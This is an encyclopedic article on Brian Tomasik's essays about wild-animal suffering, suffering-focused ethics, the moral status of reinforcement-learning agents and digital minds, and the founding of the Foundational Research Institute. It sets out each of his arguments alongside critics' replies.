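# Brian Tomasik's essays and the Effective Altruism Foundation

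## The essays on suffering and wild animals, 2005 to 2013

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist who writes about how much suffering there is, which beings can feel it, and how people could reduce it. His website, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, grew out of journal entries he compiled in 2005 and has more than 130 articles on ethics, animals, consciousness and the far future. In 2013 Tomasik helped start the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020. FRI was a project of a Swiss group that later became the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways to do good.

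Tomasik's essays predate the institute, which later hosted several of them. In his early writing, he repeatedly claims that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and that most of the world's suffering probably happens in wild nature. The entry *Brian Tomasik* on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, credits him, perhaps more than any other individual, with establishing the field of wild animal welfare.

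### From a school journal to a website

Tomasik began writing philosophy regularly in 2003, when his high-school English teacher assigned a weekly 500-word journal entry. In the history he wrote for Essays on Reducing Suffering, he recalls sending a long collection of entries to a few friends in summer 2005. In June 2006 he wrote to David Pearce, a British philosopher whose *The Hedonistic Imperative* calls for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. Pearce first responded by asking how he could encourage Tomasik to get a website, and soon reserved a domain name for him. Tomasik learned HTML, converted the essays and published them under the pseudonym Alan Dawrst.

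Tomasik studied computer science at Swarthmore College until 2009, then worked as an engineer at Microsoft until 2013 and gave away a substantial part of his income. The EA Forum entry traces the first explicit argument for "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, to one of his essays. His own site had a small readership, with about 145 unique page views a day in 2013.

The site's original title was "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism". Tomasik changed it to "Essays on Reducing Suffering" in 2008, partly for tactical reasons, because many people dislike the word "utilitarianism" while almost everyone favors reducing suffering. He also changed it because he no longer held the conventional utilitarian view.

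### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on total welfare, and in the usual version enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. On Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik writes that before 2006 he was "a very ordinary utilitarian" of Peter Singer's kind. He thought it a moral priority to create new happy beings. During 2006 he read Pearce on how bad suffering can get and met a friend who believed that no happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. He came to agree that happiness could not outweigh something like torture.

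Philosophers use the term suffering-focused ethics for views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Negative utilitarianism is a strong version, which holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. In *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2013) divided it further by setting out three intuitions about the badness of suffering that cannot all be true. Depending on which one a person gives up, the result is pure negative utilitarianism (only suffering counts), a lexical-threshold view (suffering past a certain severity outweighs any amount of happiness) or negative-leaning utilitarianism (suffering counts for more than happiness). Tomasik did not know which view he held, but he thought it hardly mattered because all three have roughly the same practical implications.

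Tomasik proposed using consent to set the threshold beyond which happiness cannot outweigh suffering. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (Tomasik, 2015) presents the proposal and falls after this period, but he dates the underlying intuition to 2006. The proposal treats a person at one instant as a "person-moment". Suppose someone accepts an hour of pain for the sake of a later reward. If the sufferer would agree at every instant of that hour to go on, given what later person-moments will get, happiness can outweigh the pain. If at some instant the sufferer would give up every future good to make the pain stop, nothing that comes later compensates for it. Consent given beforehand does not change this, because the calm person who agreed is a different person-moment from the one in agony.

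The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that threshold views imply a strange jump, with one of two nearly identical pains being infinitely worse than the other. Tomasik answers that the jump falls in a natural place, at the intensity where a person would press "Stop" instead of "Continue". This locates the threshold but leaves open whether such a small difference in pain deserves such a large difference in weight. *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, an EA Forum essay that names Tomasik as a defender of threshold views, attacks them with a sequence argument. Such an argument starts with an unbearable agony and swaps it for a very slightly milder pain that lasts far longer, which seems worse. Enough of these swaps leave an enormous quantity of mild pain, and threshold theorists agree that happiness can outweigh mild pain. But if every swap made things worse, happiness could have outweighed the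 original agony too. To block the argument, Tomasik has to hold that one of the swaps is an improvement no matter how long the milder pain lasts.

Tomasik raises other problems with the theory himself. Someone who suffers a pinprick so that others may enjoy paradise has no selfish reason to agree, so the theory seems to forbid paradise because of a pinprick. To fix this, he imagines one person who will live through all the world's pleasures and pains, and asks whether that person would consent during the pinprick. He concedes that no single brain could have the experiences of every kind of creature. Readers also pointed out that someone in extreme bliss would accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it, which raises the question of why that moment should not get the veto instead. Tomasik replies only that siding with the tortured fits his intuitions better. He is a moral anti-realist,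 meaning he thinks no moral truths exist apart from what people value, so he does not expect an argument to settle the question.

In the fuller copy of the essay, on Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik says in a single line that minds much simpler than ours may be unable to express consent or to weigh a future gain against a present harm. This is the difficulty that matters most for his other work. An ant can struggle, but it can't agree to a trade. If struggling counts as refusal, then no pain an animal tries to escape can be compensated, however trivial. If it doesn't, the test can't be applied to ants. Tomasik leaves this open, although by his own count nearly all animals are roughly of this kind.

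### The 2009 essay on wild animals

Tomasik first wrote *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* in July 2009. An academic journal printed a revised version in 2015, and CLR now hosts the text as he last edited it in 2020. The argument does not depend on negative utilitarianism, because an ordinary utilitarian would also care whether suffering exceeds happiness in nature.

*The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* begins with a count of wild animals. An earlier version, preserved in the Center on Long-Term Risk's Spanish translation, *La importancia del sufrimiento de los animales salvajes*, includes a table of rough population figures. Tomasik has since revised the figures in *How Many Wild Animals Are There?*, where he calls them amateur estimates.

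| Animals alive at one time | Table in the earlier version | Tomasik's current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10⁹ |
| Livestock on land | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Birds | 10¹⁰ (land birds) | 1 to 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Mammals | 10¹¹ (land mammals) | 10¹¹ to 10¹² |
| Reptiles | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ |
| Amphibians | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ |
| Fish | left blank | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ or more |
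| Insects | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ (all land arthropods) |

Some of these estimates rest on thin evidence. One calculation of the mammal figure starts from a zoologist's guess that Britain has 285 million wild mammals, about six for each adult human. Tomasik supposes that the ratio is higher in less built-up countries, takes ten per person, and arrives at 10¹¹. Errors of that size hardly affect the argument, because an estimate of 10¹⁸ insects means some 40 million for every farm animal.

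When a lioness seizes a zebra by the throat, the zebra takes five or six minutes to die. Mice that spent five minutes exposed to a cat had trouble with memory tests weeks later. Parasites, disease, cold and hunger kill more slowly. Tomasik grants that evolution probably limits how miserable an animal can be day to day, because a traumatized animal functions badly. He sees no such limit on how bad dying can be. Once death is certain, nothing the animal feels can affect its reproduction, so there is no selection pressure to keep the experience bearable.

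The central step in Tomasik's argument concerns reproduction. Biologists have traditionally used the term "r-selected" for species that produce many young and lose almost all of them. One of Tomasik's examples is the bullfrog, which lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season. Suppose a female lays only one clutch in her life, with the minimum of 6,000 eggs. If the population is stable, an average of two offspring grow up to replace their parents, and the other 5,998, or 99.97 percent, die before adulthood.

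Tomasik considers how many of these offspring could feel anything, using a report by the European Food Safety Authority that recommended protecting fish and amphibians from the stage when they can feed themselves. This criterion excludes eggs that never hatch. If one bullfrog egg in ten becomes a feeding tadpole, there are still 598 deaths for every two adult frogs, or 299 for each adult.

These numbers alone do not show whether the frogs' suffering outweighs their happiness. If a tadpole takes one minute to die, 299 deaths add up to about five hours of pain, while a grown frog lives for several years. Suffering outweighs happiness only if dying is far worse than ordinary life is good. Tomasik believes it is, and would give up several years of life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild. Someone who would give up only a day might reach the opposite conclusion about the same frogs.

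Nobody knows whether insects suffer. Tomasik handles this uncertainty with expected value, which multiplies an amount by its probability. If insects have a one percent chance of being sentient, 10¹⁸ of them count as much as 10¹⁶ animals that certainly feel, which is still about 400,000 times the number of livestock. He adds that this argument is weaker if the intensity of feeling depends on the amount of nervous tissue. If a sentient insect's experience counts for less than 1/400,000 of a chicken's, farm animals again count for more in total, and no experiment has yet measured that ratio.

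Tomasik's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2015), the journal version, concludes that suffering "plausibly dominates happiness in nature". He argues that wild animals could have such bad lives and still not kill themselves, because most probably do not understand death, and they have no painless way to bring it about. Animals also have a will to live that is partly separate from how they feel, and hens in battery cages rarely seem to kill themselves either.

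The conclusion once seemed to have mathematical support. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who proposed "welfare biology" as a field of study, derived a theorem that evolution produces more total suffering than enjoyment whenever failures outnumber successes. Ng and Zach Groff found an error in it in 2019. Their paper *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?* explains that the balance can go either way once the error is fixed. When failure is very common, selection may favor making each failure hurt less. Tomasik updated his essay with a note on the correction. He had already acknowledged that r-selected animals might suffer less from a given injury, since they have less to lose by taking risks.

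Michael Plant, in *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, goes further and doubts that anyone can show whether the balance is positive or negative, because we have no good way to compare happiness between species. Tomasik wrote a reply. On the evidence in Tomasik's essay, Plant seems right that the net claim is unproven, though a claim qualified by "plausibly" doesn't require proof. Tomasik closes his discussion of the balance with the more modest claim that many animals in nature endure dreadful experiences whatever the total, and that claim still holds.

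### Why research and persuasion come first

Peter Singer had argued that people should leave wildlife alone, since their record of reshaping nature suggests they would do more harm than good. Tomasik answers in the Center on Long-Term Risk text that hardly any of those past interventions aimed at helping wild animals. Besides, people already alter ecosystems with every farm, road and dam, so the real choice is between different kinds of interference. He points to a study in which Matthew Clarke and Ng applied welfare economics and population ecology to the culling of starving kangaroos at an Australian army base. The analysis was crude, but it showed that one could ask the question and get somewhere. (Singer eventually took up the subject in *Animal Liberation Now*, and in a 2023 interview he credited Tomasik and the philosophers Oscar Horta and Catia Faria with influencing that decision.)

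Still, Tomasik agrees with Singer that humans do not yet know enough about ecology to intervene on a large scale without risking disaster. He wants research on which animals are sentient, what they feel from day to day, and how the balance of happiness and suffering differs between species and ecosystems. He puts persuasion ahead of this research. If more people cared about wild animals, more would study them, and later generations with far greater powers would be less likely to carry wildlife to other planets or simulate it in computers without thinking of the animals. He advises activists to start with receptive groups such as philosophers, scientists and other animal advocates, because meat-eaters already use the cruelty of nature to make concern for animals look absurd.

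The strategy had some success. Tomasik wrote in *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering* that a Facebook group on the subject had 1,370 members by August 2015.

### The case for habitat loss

In the 2009 essay, Tomasik cautiously infers that if most animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, fewer animals means less suffering. Paving over a meadow prevents the existence of the animals that would have lived there, and he writes that in some cases, perhaps many, "preventing existence may be the most humane option". He compares this with the usual argument against factory farming, that a broiler chicken would be better off never existing than spending 45 days in a crowded shed. He also warns readers not to get too enthusiastic, since other people value wilderness and the cause would make enemies.

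Tomasik (2016) later put his view more bluntly in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*. Ng had recommended environmental preservation as a way to help animals, and Tomasik replied that habitat loss "should in general be encouraged rather than opposed". An essay on applied welfare biology on the Essays on Reducing Suffering website explains the reasoning at more length. Most animals are small and short-lived and have many offspring, so the number of them an ecosystem can support is what matters. That number depends on limiting factors such as plant growth, moisture, temperature and dissolved oxygen. When plants grow less, fewer of these animals are born. In *Efforts to Help Wild Animals Should Be Effective, Not Idealistic*, Tomasik therefore prefers changing land use to interfering with predators, because removing them has effects that are hard to foresee.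 He makes an exception for predators of large herbivores, since more deer, for example, would eat more plants and leave less food for vast numbers of smaller animals.

The philosopher Kyle Johannsen accepts much of the bleak picture of life in the wild but rejects the conclusion Tomasik draws from it. In *To Assist or Not to Assist?* (2020), Johannsen takes a moderate deontological position, on which some acts are wrong even when they would bring about a better result, unless the benefit is large enough. He holds that the duty not to kill or displace animals is stricter than the duty to prevent their suffering. Bulldozing a forest harms the animals living in it, and they still matter even if their unborn descendants are spared suffering. Johannsen supports careful attempts to improve wild animals' lives, but not the deliberate destruction of their habitat.

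Tomasik rejects Johannsen's premise. He writes in the 2009 piece that if we care about animals because we don't want them to suffer, and not just to "keep our moral house clean", our personal connection to the suffering shouldn't matter. In *I'm Not a Speciesist; I'm Just a Utilitarian* (2016), he sympathizes with a formula from Robert Nozick, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On that view, strict rules against harm apply among humans, where they support trust and cooperation, while the treatment of animals is judged by its consequences. Someone who shares Johannsen's premise doesn't have to accept this, but Johannsen's objection has less force against milder versions of Tomasik's proposal, such as not restoring a wetland, which kill and displace far fewer animals. A moderate deontologist also allows the rule against harm to give way when enough is at stake. That may be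 the case with populations in the quintillions, if the animals do suffer and their suffering outweighs everything else in their lives.

Tyler John and Jeff Sebo question that condition in their 2020 chapter *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*. They call Tomasik's position the "Logic of the Logger", a play on the "logic of the larder", the old claim that people do farm animals a favor by breeding them for food. They assess the position in consequentialist terms, as Tomasik does, and find that it depends on open questions about wild animals' welfare, the ethics of creating and preventing lives, and the practical effects of clearing habitats, including how it might affect human attitudes toward animals. They don't rule out that it could be right in some circumstances, but they think it is unjustified on present evidence and favor interventions that respect animals' lives and autonomy.

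This is the stronger challenge, and Tomasik's own call for research before intervention makes it harder to resist. His essays suggest a partial answer, based more on his values than on ecology. A pure negative utilitarian gives happiness no weight, so any lasting fall in the number of sentient animals is a gain unless the fall itself causes more suffering than it prevents. This holds whether or not suffering exceeds happiness in nature, so neither Plant's doubts nor the repair of Ng's theorem makes much difference. Readers who think that a frog's good years count for something can't use that answer. Strictly, neither can anyone who relies on the consent test, because it doesn't apply to tadpoles.

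Tomasik's practical advice is also more restrained than the 2016 essay's title. In the applied welfare biology essay on Essays on Reducing Suffering, he writes that destroying habitat often conflicts with global peace and stability, which he thinks matter more for the amount of future suffering. Losing topsoil, for example, would probably mean fewer insects in the long run, but he does not treat that as decisive. He advises animal advocates to focus mostly on preventing wild-animal suffering that does not exist yet.

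## The founding of the institute and the essays on digital sentience, 2013 to 2017

In July 2013 Tomasik ran a Facebook poll to choose a name for a new institute that would also study suffering that does not exist yet. It became the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, begun by Issa Rice, dates its founding to the same month. Tomasik left Microsoft that October to focus on research, and FRI had a website by April 2014.

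On his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik described the work as a collaboration with "friends in Switzerland". These friends had formed GBS Switzerland, a Basel association that was the local chapter of a German foundation. GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to EAF in November 2015. Kaj Sotala, a researcher at FRI, called it the research arm of EAF in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*.

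Tomasik wanted an institute for basic research because he doubted that he could tell helpful projects from harmful ones. As a teenager he encouraged his parents to support environmental groups. He later judged that these groups often do harm, because they preserve habitats full of suffering animals. In 2009 he gave money to the group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI. About a year later he worried that its work did more harm than good, but by 2014 he endorsed it again. He concluded that people who want to reduce suffering should study such questions for several years before they commit to particular campaigns.

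### Who founded FRI, and what Tomasik did there

Accounts of the founding differ. In his résumé, Tomasik writes that he "cofounded" FRI and helped to create and organize it. The Effective Altruism Foundation writes on its projects page that "we founded" the institute in 2013, which must refer to its Swiss predecessors, since EAF took over their work only in 2015. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists Jonas Vollmer as co-founder and Tomasik only as an advisor. An older version of the page also names Lucius Caviola as a co-founder of both the institute and EAF. These accounts are consistent if Tomasik was one of several people who started FRI within a Swiss association.

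Tomasik worked for FRI as a researcher from 2013, writing essays and scholarly articles. He says he raised its entire 2015 budget and hired its first full-time employee. Notes from a conversation in October 2016 give his title as Research Lead. He later became an unpaid adviser, and CLR still listed him as one in November 2026.

No source lists Tomasik as holding a position at EAF itself. His résumé does not mention one, he is not on EAF's current board, and he was not on the academic advisory board it had from 2018 to 2020.

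FRI was tiny at first. According to accounts published by the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), its two predecessors, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, spent CHF 29,204 on research in 2014, or 3.7 percent of the total, and this covered a separate blog as well as FRI. In 2015 they spent CHF 72,261 on FRI, or 6.5 percent of the total. If that was FRI's whole budget, it was roughly what Tomasik raised. In 2016 EAF assigned about CHF 491,000 in donations to FRI, but by then Tomasik had written his main essays on digital minds.

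### Where the essays appeared

Tomasik published on both FRI's website and his own, Essays on Reducing Suffering. Four essays on digital minds and consciousness, written between December 2013 and August 2014, appeared on FRI's site, and he also lists them in the index of his own. The typesetting file for *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) is on his site but has FRI's name and address in the page footer. Other pieces stayed on his site, including a companion to that paper and an essay on how to interpret a physical system as a mind.

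After the renaming, CLR listed the four essays among its researchers' publications. An April 2024 copy of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Publications* page labels each essay "CLR Website" and gives the month in 2013 or 2014 when Tomasik wrote it, years before the name CLR existed. In 2026 CLR's site still had three of the essays in full and a page that summarizes the fourth, the reinforcement-learning paper, and links to the text.

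A PDF of *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2015) is labeled a "Position paper by the Effective Altruism Foundation", though it identifies Tomasik as a researcher at the institute. The PDF uses the name Center on Long-Term Risk despite its 2015 date, so somebody must have revised it after the institute took that name.

### Suffering subroutines

Digital sentience is the capacity, if any, of software or simulated minds to have experiences that matter morally. In *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), Tomasik writes that he learned of the issue from the researcher Carl Shulman in 2009 and coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" in 2011. He used it for processes that may suffer while a computer runs them for some other purpose, such as solving an engineering problem. He distinguished them from "sentient simulations", which are deliberate models of organisms accurate enough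 to count as conscious.

The dialogue is between "Brian" and a skeptic named Alice. She argues that sentience was useful to animals because they competed with each other, whereas all the parts of an AI would serve one goal. Brian answers with global workspace theory, a leading scientific account of consciousness. According to this theory, many unconscious processes in the brain work on incoming sensations in parallel and compete for attention, and consciousness is the broadcasting of the winning information to the brain's systems for memory, learning and action.

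Brian points out that systems other than brains also work this way. Reporters compete for airtime, and a news program broadcasts the winning story to viewers who remember it and act on it. A stock exchange sends each new price to trading programs, which adjust their orders and save the price to learn from later. A future AI might likewise divide research on string theory among teams of subprograms that compete for computing power. Its designers could motivate these teams with small pleasures for each discovery, or with brief relief from constant discomfort. If both designs produced the same physics, people who cared about suffering could ask for the one that used pleasure, and little would be lost.

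The analogies are vivid but stretch global workspace theory a long way. The theory explains why a person is conscious of some information in the brain and not of the rest. It does not follow that anything with a similar structure is conscious, and Tomasik cites a warning against this inference in a footnote. When Alice asks whether he really thinks stock exchanges are conscious, Brian says he doesn't know. Shulman objected instead that there could be happy subroutines too, and he preferred the neutral term "sentient subroutines". The dialogue does not show that suffering subroutines would be more common than happy ones.

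Tomasik later added a reply to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had proposed that a being suffers only if it is conscious, experiences the suffering as its own, finds the experience negative and cannot doubt that it is so. Tomasik thinks these conditions are too strict. A depressed person may feel that the whole world is bad without thinking of the badness as "mine", and someone who steps on a sharp object may be unsure for a moment whether it hurts. These are good counterexamples to the second and fourth conditions. Tomasik interprets the other two broadly: he holds that every system is at least marginally conscious, and he is willing to count any information that produces avoidance as negative. These interpretations imply traces of suffering nearly everywhere, but Metzinger would be unlikely to accept them.

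### The argument from reinforcement learning

Tomasik made a more specific case in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014). In reinforcement learning (RL), a programmer sets a program's goal by specifying rewards, and the program learns how to get them. From its current state, the program chooses an action, moves to a new state and may receive a reward, which is a number. Over many trials, it adjusts its choices to collect as much reward as possible, usually counting later rewards slightly less than immediate ones.

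One common method, temporal-difference learning, makes the adjustments by measuring how wrong the program's last prediction was:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the total future reward the program predicted from its old state, r is the reward it has just received, V(s′) is its prediction from the new state, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards, for example 0.99. Suppose a program predicts 5 from pressing a lever, receives 8, and the task then ends, so that V(s′) is zero. The error δ is 3, and the program raises its estimate. After enough presses, it predicts the 8 it receives, and δ is zero.

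Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain behave very much like δ, the reward prediction error in reinforcement learning (RL). Tomasik bases his argument on this similarity. He says that sentience comes in degrees, which depend on the number and complexity of the welfare-related operations a mind performs. RL programs perform simplified versions of some brain operations that matter to an animal's welfare, so he concludes that these programs deserve "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical consideration". He thinks people who see consciousness as all or nothing should still give some probability to the idea that these programs have experiences.

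The argument's weak point is the link between learning and feeling. A blog post, *Do reinforcement learning systems feel pain or pleasure?* (2016), argues that pain and pleasure do not depend strongly on expectations and that a creature can have them without learning anything. A toothache, for example, keeps hurting long after it stops being a surprise. The post credits Tomasik with raising this point himself but says he gives it too little weight.

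Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts food, its dopamine spikes at the cue, whereas people get most of their pleasure from eating. Tomasik therefore suggests that pleasure corresponds to the reward r, not the error δ. But the impressive match between brains and programs concerns δ, so if he is right, the best neuroscience in the paper may not be about the part of the system that matters morally. Tomasik guesses in response that people would care less about "liking" if it occurred without learning and wanting.

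It is also unclear whether a program's reward is pleasure or merely less pain. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 10 and another gives 0. If the programmer subtracts 10 from both, the rewards become 0 and −10. In a task with a fixed number of steps, the program will still learn to prefer the same lever, because the change affects every course of action equally. Tomasik raised this puzzle in an online discussion in 2017 and said he saw no principled way that most people would accept to decide whether a simple RL program's welfare is positive or negative. This is awkward for someone whose main concern is suffering, because even if such programs matter, he cannot say whether running them is good or bad for them.

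Tomasik did not treat the issue as urgent. In the companion piece on Essays on Reducing Suffering, he ranks the RL programs of the time below insects and says the moral stakes lie in the huge number of more sophisticated programs that people will run later. According to the EA Forum's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners* entry, the paper inspired a group of that name, whose founders included the AI researchers Jan Leike and Mayank Daswani. In 2015 those two proposed formally defining an RL program's happiness as the error δ, but Tomasik thought that pleasure, meaning the reward itself, was morally more relevant.

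### From eliminativism to degrees of moral weight

Much of this depends on the claim that sentience comes in degrees, which Tomasik supports in the RL paper with an argument from evolution. If sentience were all or nothing, then at some point two wholly unconscious parents must have had a conscious child, although the brains of parents and children differ only slightly. This is a reasonable argument against a sudden jump, but it does not show that simple systems have any sentience, because sentience could grow gradually from zero.

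His stronger reason comes from his view of what consciousness is. In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), he compares consciousness to *élan vital*, the special force that people once thought separated living things from dead matter. Biologists stopped looking for that force and described metabolism and reproduction instead. Tomasik thinks it would likewise be more useful to describe what a given mind does. He does not deny that people have experiences, but he regards "consciousness" as a label that people apply to physical processes, like "table" or "nation", and not as a further property to discover. On this view, an eliminativist who is asked whether insects feel pain should answer by describing insect behavior and nervous systems, because those details are part of what "pain" means.

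On this view nobody will ever discover that a program is "really" conscious, so people who care about suffering have to choose which physical operations to care about. Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, starts with a human brain in agony, which probably classifies a stimulus as bad, focuses attention on it, learns to avoid it, stores aversive memories and tries to escape even at the expense of other goals. If these operations make agony bad, ignoring them elsewhere seems arbitrary. A simple reinforcement learning program has crude forms of one or two of them, so it gets a little moral weight. A fruit fly, with about 100,000 neurons, gets far more than a doll that blinks.

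Tomasik attributes some trace of consciousness to everything, not only to programs, a position he calls "functionalist panpsychism". He defines a computation as any lawlike change from input conditions to output conditions, so every physical process is one. He describes his position as a kind of poetry. He claims only that no line in nature separates the behavior of particles from that of brains, not that particles have hidden feelings.

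Tomasik recommends setting a system's degree of consciousness by how much moral concern people feel for it. Under this theory, the system's consciousness cannot be the reason for that concern, a drawback he openly accepts. Someone who feels no concern for a reinforcement learning program is making no factual mistake, and Tomasik can only ask whether that person is being consistent when similar processes in a mouse seem to matter. He grants that it is legitimate to care about some physical processes and not others.

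Magnus Vinding rejects this picture in *Consciousness Realism*. He holds that what torture is like for the victim is a fact about the world, which no outside interpretation can change. He quotes Tomasik as saying that we are not conscious "but only think we are", which is blunter than the 2014 essay. Keith Frankish, a philosopher whom Tomasik quotes with approval, discusses a similar worry in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024). Frankish denies that experience has the special inner properties philosophers often ascribe to it. Some critics take this to mean that consciousness does not exist, and they object on ethical grounds. Tomasik replies that everything people valued about experience is still there, including whatever is happening in a fish that suffocates on the deck of a boat. That reply works for readers who already think the physical process itself is bad, but Vinding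 thinks it leaves out what made the process bad, namely what it is like for the one who suffers.

### Muehlhauser on electrons and furniture

Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, shared most of Tomasik's assumptions. Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker that wanted to know which kinds of beings its grants should try to help. In its notes, *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), both men agree that consciousness is physical, depends on what a system does and has no sharp boundary. They disagree about whether simple things have very little moral weight or none.

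Muehlhauser argued that a concept can be vague without applying to everything. "Furniture" is vague, for example, but an electron is not even slightly furniture. Likewise, someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel a faint affection for sea slugs. He suggested that Tomasik's panpsychism was just a case of "pan-everythingism about everything", and therefore uninformative.

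Tomasik replied that tiny weights matter to anyone who wants to maximize something, because large numbers can make up for them. The universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons. In the notes' illustration, an electron fits the concept "conscious" to a degree of 0.01 percent and a human to 99 percent. If moral weight were proportional to fit, the electrons would count for as much as 10⁷⁶ people, and what happens to humans and animals would have a negligible effect on the total. Tomasik had no actual estimate and found it unappealing that fundamental physics might outweigh everything else. He proposed dividing his concern among several moral theories, somewhat as a parliament divides votes among parties, so that no single theory dominates.

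Muehlhauser seems to have the stronger argument. A boundary can be vague without everything lying partly inside it, and Tomasik has to add something to his view to avoid the consequences of claiming that everything does. But the two may differ little in practice, because if Tomasik's weights fell steeply enough, he would treat electrons and simple programs as Muehlhauser does.

How steeply moral weights fall matters a great deal for insects and more complex software. One rough rule Tomasik mentioned compares numbers of neurons, and another compares their square roots. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a fruit fly would count for about 1/860,000 of a person by the first rule and 1/930 by the second. For programs, he suggested comparing lines of code or processing steps. Muehlhauser objected that a gigantic table of stored answers could imitate a brain using more steps than the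 brain does, and that he would not care about it morally. The two agreed that experiments might never settle such differences.

### Johnson's critique and the replies

Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute published a critique of FRI's views on consciousness in July 2017, according to Timelines. Johnson admired FRI's goal but thought its philosophy made the goal unreachable. One of his main complaints was that if suffering has no objective definition, people who disagree about which beings suffer can only compare intuitions. He noted that Tomasik and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both explain consciousness as computation, yet Tomasik believes that animals suffer on a vast scale, while Yudkowsky was confident that they do not suffer at all. A theory that cannot settle whether animals suffer would be little help in deciding whether an unfamiliar AI does.

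Max Daniel, then FRI's executive director, answered that "table" has no objective definition either, yet people talk about tables without trouble. Johnson replied that FRI wanted to use the word "suffering" far outside its usual setting, for simulated brains and video-game characters, where a loose definition fails. Johnson is right that Tomasik's view gives no neutral way to resolve such disputes. This is a reason to want an objective theory of suffering, but it does not show that one exists. Johnson's institute was trying to build such a theory, assuming that every experience corresponds to a precise mathematical object.

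Johnson's main objection was that no objective fact determines which computation a physical system is performing. If someone shakes a bag of popcorn, a sufficiently inventive observer can interpret the kernels' movements as a program that simulates torture, though under a different interpretation the same movements simulate nothing of the sort. On this view, if suffering is a kind of computation, there is no fact about whether the bag contains any suffering.

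Tomasik had already acknowledged the difficulty on Essays on Reducing Suffering. He proposed giving more weight to interpretations that are simple and reliable, and that would still hold if the inputs had been different. The popcorn interpretation does badly on all of these criteria, because the observer has to invent it after the fact and a slightly different shake would ruin it. In the discussion that followed Johnson's critique, another participant suggested computer scientist Scott Aaronson's test of whether access to the process would help anyone solve the problem faster. Tomasik thought this useful but incomplete. Such criteria rule out popcorn for practical purposes, but people still have to choose the criteria. Tomasik did not mind this, since he thinks people choose what to value anyway, but it was Johnson's central objection.

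He also warned that a group could dangerously justify almost anything if it believed that suffering is what is bad, that eliminating it is critically important and that each person must define it, though he added that FRI had always been thoughtful and cooperative. Tomasik replied that his focus on suffering came from a visceral feeling that nothing else compares with extreme suffering, not from his theory of consciousness, and that he would have kept this focus even if consciousness had turned out to be a separate property of the world.

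FRI's other researchers mostly disputed that the theory was FRI's. Sotala wrote that he worked at FRI without being convinced of the theory, and that none of the three papers he was then preparing depended on it. Another colleague said that people who believed in irreducible conscious experience had worked at FRI too. Tomasik recalled that when FRI put his consciousness essays on its site, it planned to add an article defending a rival view for balance, but nobody wrote it.

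## From Tomasik's essays on AI to the idea of s-risks, 2011 to 2019

Tomasik thought digital minds mattered mostly because of how many there could one day be, which depends on whether a civilization from Earth spreads into space. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) gives a probability of about 70 percent that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. Tomasik's *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, a list of mostly quick guesses, puts it at 72 percent. Both figures cover only suffering. Tomasik accepts that colonization would plausibly increase happiness too, so a reader who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering could accept both estimates and still favor colonization.

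### Why space colonization would add suffering

Settlers might take animals to other planets, or enthusiasts might send out capsules to start life on lifeless ones. Tomasik worried more about computers, because he expected human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred years at most, while making a planet habitable would take thousands. Almost any planet could also supply material for computers that simulate life, whereas only some can support it. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what aliens are like, and most of the simulated animals would die in pain soon after birth. Rival AIs might also simulate wars in detail before fighting them, and suffering subroutines would add to the total suffering.

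David Pearce had suggested "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik replies that nobody has found such animals, that they might not feel anything we would recognize as suffering, and that environmentalists would want to leave them alone. His main answer is that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilization that captured much more could run far more minds than biology ever has. Total suffering would then rise unless very few of those minds suffered, even if every planet within reach were full of suffering and people were determined to end it.

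That last condition is the most doubtful, because nobody knows how much suffering the computations of the far future would involve, and designers who cared about it might keep it very low. Tomasik doubts that they would care enough, since many brilliant people today know what farm animals go through and still eat meat. He responds similarly to those who say humanity should survive, learn more and then decide whether to spread. Their plan assumes that future people would stop if spreading turned out to be bad, but he expects most of them to use any new source of computing power to run more minds.

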